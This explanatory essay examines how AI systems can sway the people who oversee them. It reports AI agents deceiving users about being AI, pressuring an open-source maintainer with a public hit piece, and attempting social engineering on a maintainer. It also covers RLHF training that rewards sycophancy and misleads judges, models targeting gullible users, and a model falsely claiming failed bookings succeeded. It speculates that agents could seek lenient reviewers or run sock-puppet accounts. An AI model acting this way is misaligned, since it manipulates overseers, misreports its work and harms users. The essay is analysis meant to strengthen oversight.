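Most people start out deeply sceptical that AI can be sentient, or capable of feeling. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a study of reactions to Emma, an imaginary AI indistinguishable from a human. In it, 70% of participants rated Emma less sentient than an ant. Describing Emma as a digital copy of a human brain raised the ratings only slightly. This counts against the fear that human-like behaviour will easily convince the public that an AI is sentient, but an overseer may hesitate without being convinced. Some participants in Horstmann and colleagues' study felt sorry for a robot, though most people would presumably also rate it less sentient than an ant.

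This leaves open whether any AI system has interests, but it suggests that a plea is poor evidence either way, because a model trained on human writing can produce one whether or not it feels anything. Long, Sebo and colleagues can accept this, since they want companies to look for better evidence than what a model says about itself. The two sides would still disagree about how much a possible interest should count against a shutdown. That conflict is usually milder than the robot's plea suggests, because an overseer can stop a language model and keep its weights, and the company can run it again if the decision turns out to be wrong.

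## What do scams and social engineering show about people who guard something?

An overseer guards something, such as customer data, a payment system or the power to decide which code goes into a product. Few of the experiments on warmth and attachment gave people anything to guard. Criminals target people who guard things every day, and many succeed through social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring a person to get access, money or approval without having to break a technical barrier.

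### How a romance scam builds trust

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on AI in this kind of crime. It examines "romance-baiting", in which a scammer befriends or courts someone online and then leads them into a fake investment. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations in Southeast Asia and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 had been low-level scammers, most of whom traffickers had forced into the work. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

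Workers in the scam first contact large numbers of strangers, find out who has money and who seems lonely, and drop anyone who replies rarely or keeps expressing doubts. A worker then talks to the target every day for weeks or months, becoming part of their routine, sharing an invented life story and taking up their interests. The worker gradually brings up investing, as friendly advice. When the target puts money into a fake investment platform, it shows a profit and often lets them withdraw some of it. The worker then presses them to invest much more.

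The withdrawal is persuasive because it feels like a test of the platform. The victim asks for a small sum and receives it, but the scammers run the platform and decided to pay. An overseer who checks an agent's claim by reading the agent's own summary makes a similar mistake.

The gangs behind these scams discard the sceptics, so a profitable scam doesn't mean that the average person would give in. An AI agent normally can't choose its overseer. But if several reviewers share a queue, an agent that learned which of them was lenient could try to time its requests to reach that person.

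In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and gaining their trust. They then passed each target to senior staff, who took the money. From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 they interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it mainly to translate and polish messages and to draft replies. The researchers heard of no gang that had given the whole job of building trust to an AI. Insiders said the main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper.

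### A week with two strangers

To test whether an AI could do that job, the researchers ran an experiment with 22 people, mostly from a university community. Each participant spent a week texting two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants thought that the study was about how people form relationships online and that both partners were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training. The other was an AI agent that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both now old. It had a life story, made typing mistakes and waited before replying. Both partners followed the same general plan, which the researchers had based on real scams but limited to friendship. On the seventh day, each tried to get the participant to install a harmless phone app.

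Participants trusted the AI more than the human partner, according to a combined score from three questionnaires (*p* = 0.007). More of them also installed the app the AI recommended (46%, or about ten people) than the one the human recommended (18%, or about four).

The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust (*p* = 0.004) and on how connected people felt to it (*p* = 0.020). The difference on reliability could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.076). This is worrying for oversight, because approval should depend on how reliable the agent is, and people did more of what the AI asked without clearly considering it more reliable.

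But the result for the app is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some people may just have found the productivity app more useful. Gressel and colleagues describe the gap as significant, but with so few people, it would be significant on an exact test for paired choices only if all four who installed the human's app had also installed the AI's.

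The human partners were also fairly easy to outperform. They had neither months of practice nor a gang threatening them, and the researchers accept that real scammers would probably do better. Participants also had much more contact with the AI, sending it between 70% and 80% of their messages. One called it "a very good listener", and another said its company was "almost addictive". The AI may therefore have won trust partly through the amount of contact, not only through skilful wording.

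Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and those who stayed lost nothing by installing the app. Gressel and colleagues argue that their participants probably knew more about technology than typical victims do, so the danger may be greater outside the university. But the participants had been told to keep talking, and people who join a university study have good reason to assume that nobody in it will harm them.

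### Asking whether it is an AI

Some participants suspected the AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them accepted its explanations. When it forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, an apology for being forgetful was enough to satisfy them.

Asking the agent whether it was an AI would not have helped. The researchers gave its instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, and asked each model five questions 20 times. Some were direct questions about whether it was an AI, and others appealed to ethics or said the person was uncomfortable. In 300 attempts, no model admitted to being an AI. The developers had trained these models to disclose it, but one plain instruction to hide it overrode that training. Newer models may behave differently.

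At the end of the week, the researchers told participants that one of their partners had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 then picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see earlier clues as obvious once we know the answer. The question was also much easier by then, because participants only had to decide which of two partners was more like a machine. Either way, participants had seen the clues during the week but had no reason to put them together. This fits Levine's theory that people believe others until something triggers suspicion.

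An overseer already knows that the agent is an AI, so this deception can't work on them. But they may be just as unlikely to suspect that it is working against them. A strange entry in an agent's log could seem harmless for months, then obviously suspicious once someone announced that one of the team's agents had been sabotaging the work.

Automatic filters also had trouble detecting the friendly part of the scam. Gressel and colleagues used a language model to write 250 week-long romance scam conversations that stopped before anyone asked for money, then ran them through content filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google. Meta's filter flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2% of the romance scams. OpenAI's flagged 18.8% of the romance scams. All of these flags were mistakes, such as labeling an affectionate joke as harassment. The filters checked messages one at a time, and no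 single message contained anything wrong.

### A maintainer who needed help

The best-documented case of social engineering against a gatekeeper is the attack on XZ Utils, whose attackers were apparently human. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby and decided which changes to accept. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs from public records how he came to share that power with an attacker.

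In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless change, followed by several useful ones. From April 2022, other accounts began to complain about slow progress and demand a new maintainer. Most of their email addresses have never appeared anywhere else, so the accounts were probably fake. Collin replied that he had been struggling, mostly because of long-term mental health problems. Meanwhile, Tan kept helping. By the end of June, Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already", and by the end of the year Tan could change the code directly.

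Tan then did more than a year of ordinary maintenance before hiding a back door in the program in February 2024. The back door would have let the attacker run commands on other people's computers without logging in. Andres Freund, a developer from outside the project, found it about five weeks later, when it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used kinds of Linux.

Reciprocity seems to have played a part. Both times Collin explained at some length why Tan might get a bigger role, he mentioned Tan's help. He also had good practical reasons, since he couldn't keep up with the work and Tan had a record of doing it well. Open-source projects often find new maintainers this way, and the emails can't show how much gratitude, judgement and exhaustion each contributed to the decision.

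The complaints made Tan's help more valuable by adding to the burden it relieved. After the attack, Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024) warned in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* that this kind of attack exploits maintainers' sense of duty. They advised maintainers to notice when an exchange makes them feel inadequate or as if they aren't doing enough.

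The same alert describes a failed attempt. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, received a series of similar emails under different names. The senders urged the foundation to fix unspecified security problems in a popular project and asked to become maintainers, although they had done little work on it. The foundation gave none of them access. The senders had skipped the months of useful work, and they were dealing with an organisation that had security policies, whereas Collin was mostly on his own. Either difference could explain why they failed.

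Useful work is normally decent evidence of good faith because it takes effort, and few people would spend more than two years improving a compression program just to betray its maintainer. An AI agent can produce the same work with far less effort, which makes the work less informative, as happened with the cover letters on Freelancer.com. Good patches from an agent are still evidence of its competence, but they are weaker evidence of what it will do once it has more access.

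Collin's trust also affected people who had never dealt with Tan. Debian's developers added the first compromised version to their development system two days after Tan released it. Tan had hidden the malicious code among the program's test files, which reviewers had little reason to examine closely. Security keys, which help stop thieves from logging in with stolen passwords, wouldn't have prevented this, because Collin gave Tan access willingly.

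AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an AI model that tried social engineering on an open-source maintainer during a test. The model was less successful than Tan because the maintainer refused to approve its malicious code.

### An agent that tried shame

Another AI agent put pressure on a maintainer in February 2026, this time in public. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, had offered a change to matplotlib, a popular free tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, turned it down. The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and linked to it in the discussion of its code. Shambaugh called this an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

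It didn't work. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human involved in new contributions, and that the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. They later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth making, so they wouldn't have accepted it from anyone.

The agent was in a much weaker position than Jia Tan. It doesn't seem to have done Shambaugh any favours first, it attacked openly, and the project already had a policy that settled the matter. So its failure is poor evidence of what would happen if an agent spent a year being useful before it asked for something. Failed attempts are also more likely to become known. Shambaugh refused and wrote about it, but a maintainer who gave in might never mention it, or never realise it.

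Bystanders were easier to persuade. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's post. This is one person's impression, and he was the agent's target. But it suggests that an agent could also put pressure on overseers by persuading other people. An overseer may have to justify a refusal to managers or customers who have read only the agent's version of events.

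The agent may not have acted alone. Its anonymous operator said they had not ordered the attack or read the post before it appeared. They also shared the file that defined the agent's personality, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not back down. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI.

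### What the fraud figures count

In April 2026 the FBI published its first figures on AI-related fraud, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reported. The figures cover complaints Americans made in 2025. The table compares them with the totals in PPC Land and the fraud figures in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The averages in the last column are calculated from the other two columns.

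| Type of complaint | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions AI | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |
| Cyber-enabled fraud | about 453,000 | $17.7 billion | $39,100 |
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |

Complaints that mention AI account for about 4% of all losses. The average loss in these complaints is almost the same as for cyber-enabled fraud in general, so there is no sign here that AI makes a typical scam more lucrative. The comparison is crude, however, because the mix of crimes differs. Investment scams account for $632 million, or about 70%, of the AI-related losses and $8.6 billion of all losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

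The FBI says the AI figures may be too low, and the WhatsApp experiment shows one reason: people who don't realise they have been talking to an AI can't mention it in a complaint. The figures also combine very different uses of AI, including forging identity documents, cloning voices and holding conversations. A cloned voice impersonates someone the victim already trusts, so the scammer doesn't need to build new rapport.

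Criminals also use chatbots to build trust. *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (Schneier, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a Cambodian network that OpenAI disrupted. Its members used ChatGPT while running several kinds of scam. Some posed as people looking for a partner before bringing up investments in cryptocurrency or gold, and others impersonated the police and demanded fines. The network used both affection and fear, but OpenAI's description doesn't show which made more money.

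### When the overseer knows it is an AI

Romance scams work largely because the victim believes they are talking to a person, whom they hope to meet and perhaps spend their life with. An overseer has no such hope about a coding agent, and people in the German experiment felt less close to a partner when they believed it was an AI. The WhatsApp result therefore probably overstates how much emotional trust an openly artificial partner would gain in a week.

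Shame and guilt probably work less well too when an overseer knows it is dealing with an AI. The American players who exploited an AI felt little guilt about it, and Shambaugh held firm against an agent that tried to shame him. But the complaints that wore Collin down seemed to come from several disappointed users. An agent with internet access could open accounts under human names and use them to support its own request, and an overseer who knows the agent is an AI may not know that it also controls those accounts.

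A record of good work is the feature that carries over best to AI, because it doesn't depend on seeming human. The players in the trivia game knew that their assistant was an AI, but they kept giving it influence for too long after it turned against them because it had usually been right before. Jia Tan's method was similar but much slower. Being liked may have helped, but the method could work on an overseer who felt nothing for the agent.

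The target's needs also matter. Romance scammers look for lonely people, and Tan found a maintainer with more work than he could handle. Many approvers have more requests than they can read. An agent that offered to take over some of the checking would give them real relief, but it would also be asking for the same kind of power that Collin gave Tan.

Privacy also helped the attackers. Romance scammers move their targets to private messaging apps, and much of Tan's help to Collin took place off the public mailing list, so nobody else could judge it. An approver working alone with an agent is in a similar position. The software may record every command, but nobody else is there to question the agent's repeated requests for more access.

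## Can a system learn to please its judges without anyone intending it?

A language model can learn to please people without anyone planning it, because developers train most chatbots partly on people's ratings, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From ratings to behaviour

RLHF starts from raters' choices between two answers to the same prompt. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. In the usual formula, the chance that raters prefer one answer to another is

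1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)),

where *d* is the first answer's score minus the second's. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, without letting it drift too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the ideal result. Each answer's original probability is multiplied by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is its score and *β* is how hard the developer trains, and the results are scaled to add up to one.

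Suppose a model is equally likely to give a plain, accurate reply or a warm, mistaken one. Raters choose the accurate reply 90% of the time when they can check the facts, but choose the warm one 60% of the time when they can't. With *β* set at 5, the formulas give these results.

| | Raters choose the warm reply | Warm reply's lead in score | Trained model gives the warm reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
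| Raters can check | 10% | −2.2 | almost never |
| Raters can't check | 60% | 0.41 | 88% |

The model learns to give accurate replies when raters can check them and warm replies when they can't. If *β* were 1, it would give the warm reply 60% of the time on questions raters can't check, which is how often raters chose it. With harder training, it gives the warm reply much more often than raters did.

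Catching occasional glaring errors barely helps. Suppose one in ten warm replies to the uncheckable questions contains such an error, and raters reject those replies 99% of the time. Training eliminates the glaring errors but keeps the other warm replies, so the model still gives a warm, mistaken reply 87% of the time.

These percentages are invented, but evidence suggests that real raters lean the same way. Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed ratings collected by Anthropic and found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Shapira and colleagues report that this held even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), when Sharma and colleagues selected answers for high scores, the answers were sometimes less truthful and agreed more with the user.

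Shapira and colleagues have since tested how often reward models share this preference. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made the model agree with mistakes more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

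Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Only the first is a social response. If shared mistakes matter much, Shapira and colleagues expect training to produce more sycophancy when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as with a chatbot's thumbs-up button.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes a model's errors harder to catch. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general chatbot ratings. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the output, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program.

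Training raised the judges' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the output was hardly more correct. The judges also became much more likely to approve wrong output.

| Task | Wrong output approved, before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

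The judges spent at least as long on the trained models' output as on the untrained models', and the programmers wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. On the story questions, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward model wasn't given the story at all. They repeated the experiment for the general reward model with full stories, a newer language model and some smaller changes. This time training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model gained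 reward at the expense of accuracy. But they tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges.

Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many companies also have to cut long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model mimics the situation of real raters, who don't have time to read long documents.

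Given the critique, the table's figures are a poor guide to what happens when a developer trains carefully. But together the two experiments fit the worked example well. Answers became more accurate when the reward model could check them against the story, and more plausible when it couldn't. Neither experiment provides much evidence about rapport, because fabricated statistics and tangled code don't make a judge feel warmly toward the system.

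### Learning which users to please

A model usually has no information about the paid raters who will judge it, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. It often has more information about its users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a developer trains a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users.

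In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use, and some gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage those users while still giving the others sensible advice. It could tell them apart by a description of each user's character, which in the main experiment suggested that the users who rewarded encouragement were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to target these users when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

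The trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy, because nothing in those tests triggered the behaviour. An auditor who talked to it as an ordinary user would probably have found nothing wrong either.

This shows that targeting can happen, not how often it does. The researchers simulated the users and decided in advance which of them would reward bad advice. If the developer uses approvals as training data, an approver is more exposed to targeting than a paid rater, because an agent often has some information about the person it works for. Williams and colleagues point out that raters who hold the conversation themselves also reveal clues.

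### The update OpenAI withdrew

Five months after Williams and colleagues published their paper, part of the problem appeared in a product with real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. As well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

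OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores it used in training. It believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

Before the update's release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the small sample of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it sided with the users. The experts were right, but their only evidence was an impression, and the data were favourable.

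Compared with a simulation, this case is better evidence that ratings can push a real product towards flattery, though we can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes using this account. OpenAI said that the model's memory of past chats sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but did not report that the model had singled out susceptible users.

### Warmth and error

A developer can also make a model warm on purpose, without using ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real chatbot conversations and rewrote the replies to be warmer, aiming to keep their content the same. They trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

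The warm versions gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a mistaken belief, and to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, whether or not they also stated a belief.

Three of the models also went through the same training with cold replies instead of warm ones. Their accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so the training process alone doesn't explain the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on knowledge. A developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the problem.

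If two versions of a model differ only in this kind of training, an overseer should trust the warmer one slightly less. That doesn't mean warm models are less reliable in general, since a company with a better model may also make it friendlier. The tested models are also old. Ibrahim and colleagues think developers might avoid the trade-off by rewarding warmth and accuracy together or by training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, but they didn't test either remedy. Models have been getting friendlier. Kirk and colleagues measured a rise in relationship-seeking of about one point a year on a ten-point scale between 2023 and 2025.

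### What people come back for

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, distinguished between a warm manner and agreement with users. They compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of accounts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

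In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. In all three experiments, people rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again.

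In another experiment, 804 people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that was either warm and humanlike or neutral and machinelike. The style had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply agreed with them had a large effect on both. This fits the persuasion experiments, where the content of the AI's messages also seemed to matter more than rapport.

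An overseer who watches only for friendliness could therefore miss agreement, the more influential behaviour. For example, an auditor might wrongly guess that a strange log entry is harmless and ask the model about it. If the model agrees, it could reinforce the mistake as much in a flat, technical tone as in a friendly one. But people have more reason to want reassurance about a quarrel with a friend than about a log, so the effect on auditors may be smaller.

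### How well can developers train against it?

One way developers can correct for what raters reward is to subtract points from the score of any reply that agrees with a user's mistake. In the worked example, subtracting 0.41 from the warm reply's score would lower its probability from 88% back to 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. They also cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which this kind of penalty reduced sycophancy in practice.

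The penalty only prevents agreement with mistakes from increasing, so a model that agreed with them half the time before training would still do so afterwards. The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a model agrees by leaving out objections. If the detector makes systematic errors, training may teach the model to exploit them.

More accurate feedback also helps. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their output was actually correct, the models misled people far less. But developers often use human ratings because they have no automatic way to check an answer.

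Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training material, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings. In a flight-booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

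After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and could block a release over a model's behaviour. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change training and the model's written instructions.

There is little sign that the AI industry is steadily reducing sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave users more considerations in favour of their position than against it, and newer models were neither more nor less sycophantic than older ones. That measure is imperfect because some users' positions deserve more support than criticism. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

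Models differ a good deal in how much social pressure worsens their answers, which suggests that developers' choices matter. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) asked four models about dementia care and scored the quality of their answers from 0 to 7. Between the prompts with the least social pressure and those with the most, GPT-5's average fell from 7.0 to 4.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.2 to 3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 5.4 to 1.6, and Mistral Large's from 6.0 to 0.2.

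Sycophancy scores depend on how researchers measure them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites findings that a model's score changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making a claim, and that researchers often rely on an automated judge without checking whether people would agree with it.

### Selection without a plan

A model can learn to please its raters without wanting anything from them or understanding them. During training, a reply receives a score, and the developer's software makes similar replies more or less likely depending on the score. Similarly, a dog breeder who keeps the friendliest puppies from each litter will end up with dogs that people like, even though no puppy knows what the breeder is looking for.

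This process can meet the first two parts of the test for an exploitable response. Training favours warm or agreeable replies because raters responded well to them, so warmth and agreement already influence the raters, and probably other people with similar habits. Where raters can't check the facts, training also rewards warmth and agreement in wrong answers, so they stop being a reliable sign of trustworthiness.

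Looking for bad intentions could mislead an auditor. When Williams and colleagues had their trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing and rarely stated an openly harmful motive. This doesn't show that the model meant well, because written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answer.

The third part of the test is whether the cue changes an oversight decision. A rater's decision is the choice between two answers, so warmth or flattery meets this part whenever it changes that choice. For approvers and auditors, an effect on decisions needs separate evidence. Raters may also have shaped the manner of an approver's coding agent less than that of a chatbot, because developers can score code by running tests. But companies often sell the same model for both uses, so the agent may still have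 a manner that raters of ordinary conversations preferred.

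## Are people who check AI output for a living moved by it?

Most AI agents in use depend on people to notice their mistakes. In a survey of 86 deployed systems cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Unlike the volunteers in most persuasion experiments, the people who do this work check output as part of their job and often know the subject well.

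### Consultants who pushed back

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by researchers at MIT, Harvard and Warwick, examined how a model responds when professionals question it. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers followed 72 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group as they used GPT-4 to analyse an invented company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and sorted GPT-4's replies by the persuasive tactics they contained.

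All 72 consultants had tried to check GPT-4's output, so the study describes what happens when people check but doesn't measure how many do. Stackpole (2026), in Harvard Business Review, gives the number of consultants as 244, which seems to be everyone in the wider experiment.

GPT-4's replies escalated in three stages. When a consultant first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 defended it with more statistics and analysis, including large volumes of data that nobody had requested, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be more transparent, but kept its conclusion. If they still objected, it used a wider range of appeals, such as stressing its credibility, restating its logic and building rapport. It told users "You are correct in your assessment" and described the work as something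 "we" were doing. Some of its apologies shifted the blame, for example by adding that the user hadn't provided any financial data.

This is good evidence of what GPT-4 did, but the researchers didn't randomly vary its tactics, so they can't show that rapport made anyone accept a wrong answer. By the time GPT-4 was using its full range of appeals, the consultant had already received the extra data and the apologies. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, told Walsh that a user may be persuaded or just "beaten down". Walsh gives no figure for how often consultants accepted the answers they had challenged.

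Some of these replies may also have been reasonable. Someone who asks how a model reached its conclusion presumably wants to see figures, and a model with a good answer should defend it. Downes (2026) doubts that the task had a correct answer and points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023. The researchers did treat one brand as correct when scoring the consultants' recommendations, but a business case usually leaves room for disagreement.

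Five of the researchers also worked on *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), a study of how all 244 consultants used GPT-4. It found that 60% worked in constant dialogue with GPT-4. Some of these consultants asked it to check its own work, and its confident justifications sometimes convinced them of wrong answers. The most accurate group was the 14% who kept control of the analysis and used it only for particular subtasks. But the consultants chose their own way of working, so that group may simply have contained better analysts.

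Newer models also try to persuade without being asked, but they don't seem to rely mainly on charm. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audited five models in everyday conversations and found persuasive techniques in nearly all of the conversations, mostly appeals to logic or numbers. These appeals resemble GPT-4's first response to a challenge more than its later ones. They also fit the results of the political experiments, where the number of factual claims seemed to matter more than rapport.

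### Models that give way

Other experiments have found nearly the opposite problem. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models to judge whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. When the user then asked "Are you sure?", the models changed between 4% and 11% of their answers. When the user instead said the answer was wrong, they changed between 15.5% and 34%.

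The user contradicted every answer, so the user was right whenever the model was wrong. The models didn't change their wrong answers more often than their right ones, although a model with some understanding of the evidence should do so. Their average accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2%.

However, the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports that models abandoned a right answer in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%, which would lower accuracy by about 13 points, not the 6 it reports. If the trial percentages are correct, the models gave up about 32% of their right answers and 15% of their wrong ones. If the accuracy figures are correct, they gave up about 26% of their right answers and 24% of their wrong ones. In either case, a change of answer was not evidence that the original was wrong.

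Spotting fake hotel reviews is also very hard, and one of the models began at 51.5% accuracy, barely better than guessing. A model with stronger evidence might hold its position better. The paper's title refers to agents, but the models were all older ones with no tools and no task beyond judging reviews.

Medical questions produced a similar result. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* found that six models made much less accurate diagnoses when a simulated patient held a biased view of their own illness. Ordinary conversation over several turns changed accuracy by at most six points, so the patient's bias seems to have lowered accuracy more than the length of the conversation did. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gave worse advice on dementia care under social pressure, so newer models still have this weakness to some degree.

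Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that the same models were both stubborn and excessively doubtful. They asked each model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy. They let the model see its first answer in some cases and hid it in others.

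The study's main test model, a small version of Google's Gemma 3, changed its first answer 13% of the time when it could see that answer and 32% of the time when it couldn't. It never changed an answer it could see when the advice was blank. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as the rules of probability would justify, while supporting advice had roughly the right effect.

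This suggests one way to reconcile the consultants' experience with the hotel reviews. A model may defend its answer when asked to justify it, because the user has offered no alternative, but agree with the user when they state the opposite view. This is a guess, since the tasks and models differed and some consultants also disagreed outright.

### When a model's reply tells the reviewer little

Questioning a model helps a reviewer only if the model responds differently when it is wrong. Suppose a reviewer challenges an answer and the model sticks to it. The odds that the answer is right should then be multiplied by

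(share of right answers the model keeps) / (share of wrong answers the model keeps).

If a model defends 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, this factor is 3. An answer that was 60% likely to be right becomes about 82% likely once the model has defended it. If the model defends every answer, the factor is 1 and the reviewer learns nothing from the defense. In the hotel experiment the factor was about 0.97 using the accuracy figures, or 0.8 using the counts of changed answers, so a reviewer had no reason to feel reassured when one of those models defended its answer.

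Questioning a model's answer is sometimes useful. The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested changed their answers less often when they were more confident at the start, and the main model's confidence was a fairly good guide to whether it was right. A changed answer in that experiment was therefore some evidence that the first answer was wrong, though the models overreacted to criticism.

An auditor who interviews a model could run into both problems. Suppose the auditor asks why it deleted a log file. The model may offer a fluent justification. If the auditor instead says that it deleted the file to hide something, the model may apologise and agree. Either reply could be false, and the reply depends on how the auditor raised the subject, so the auditor needs evidence from outside the chat.

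### Deference to a capable machine

A reviewer can also accept a wrong answer without any social influence. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, typically because the machine seems competent. Someone can have this bias without liking the machine or ever having talked to it.

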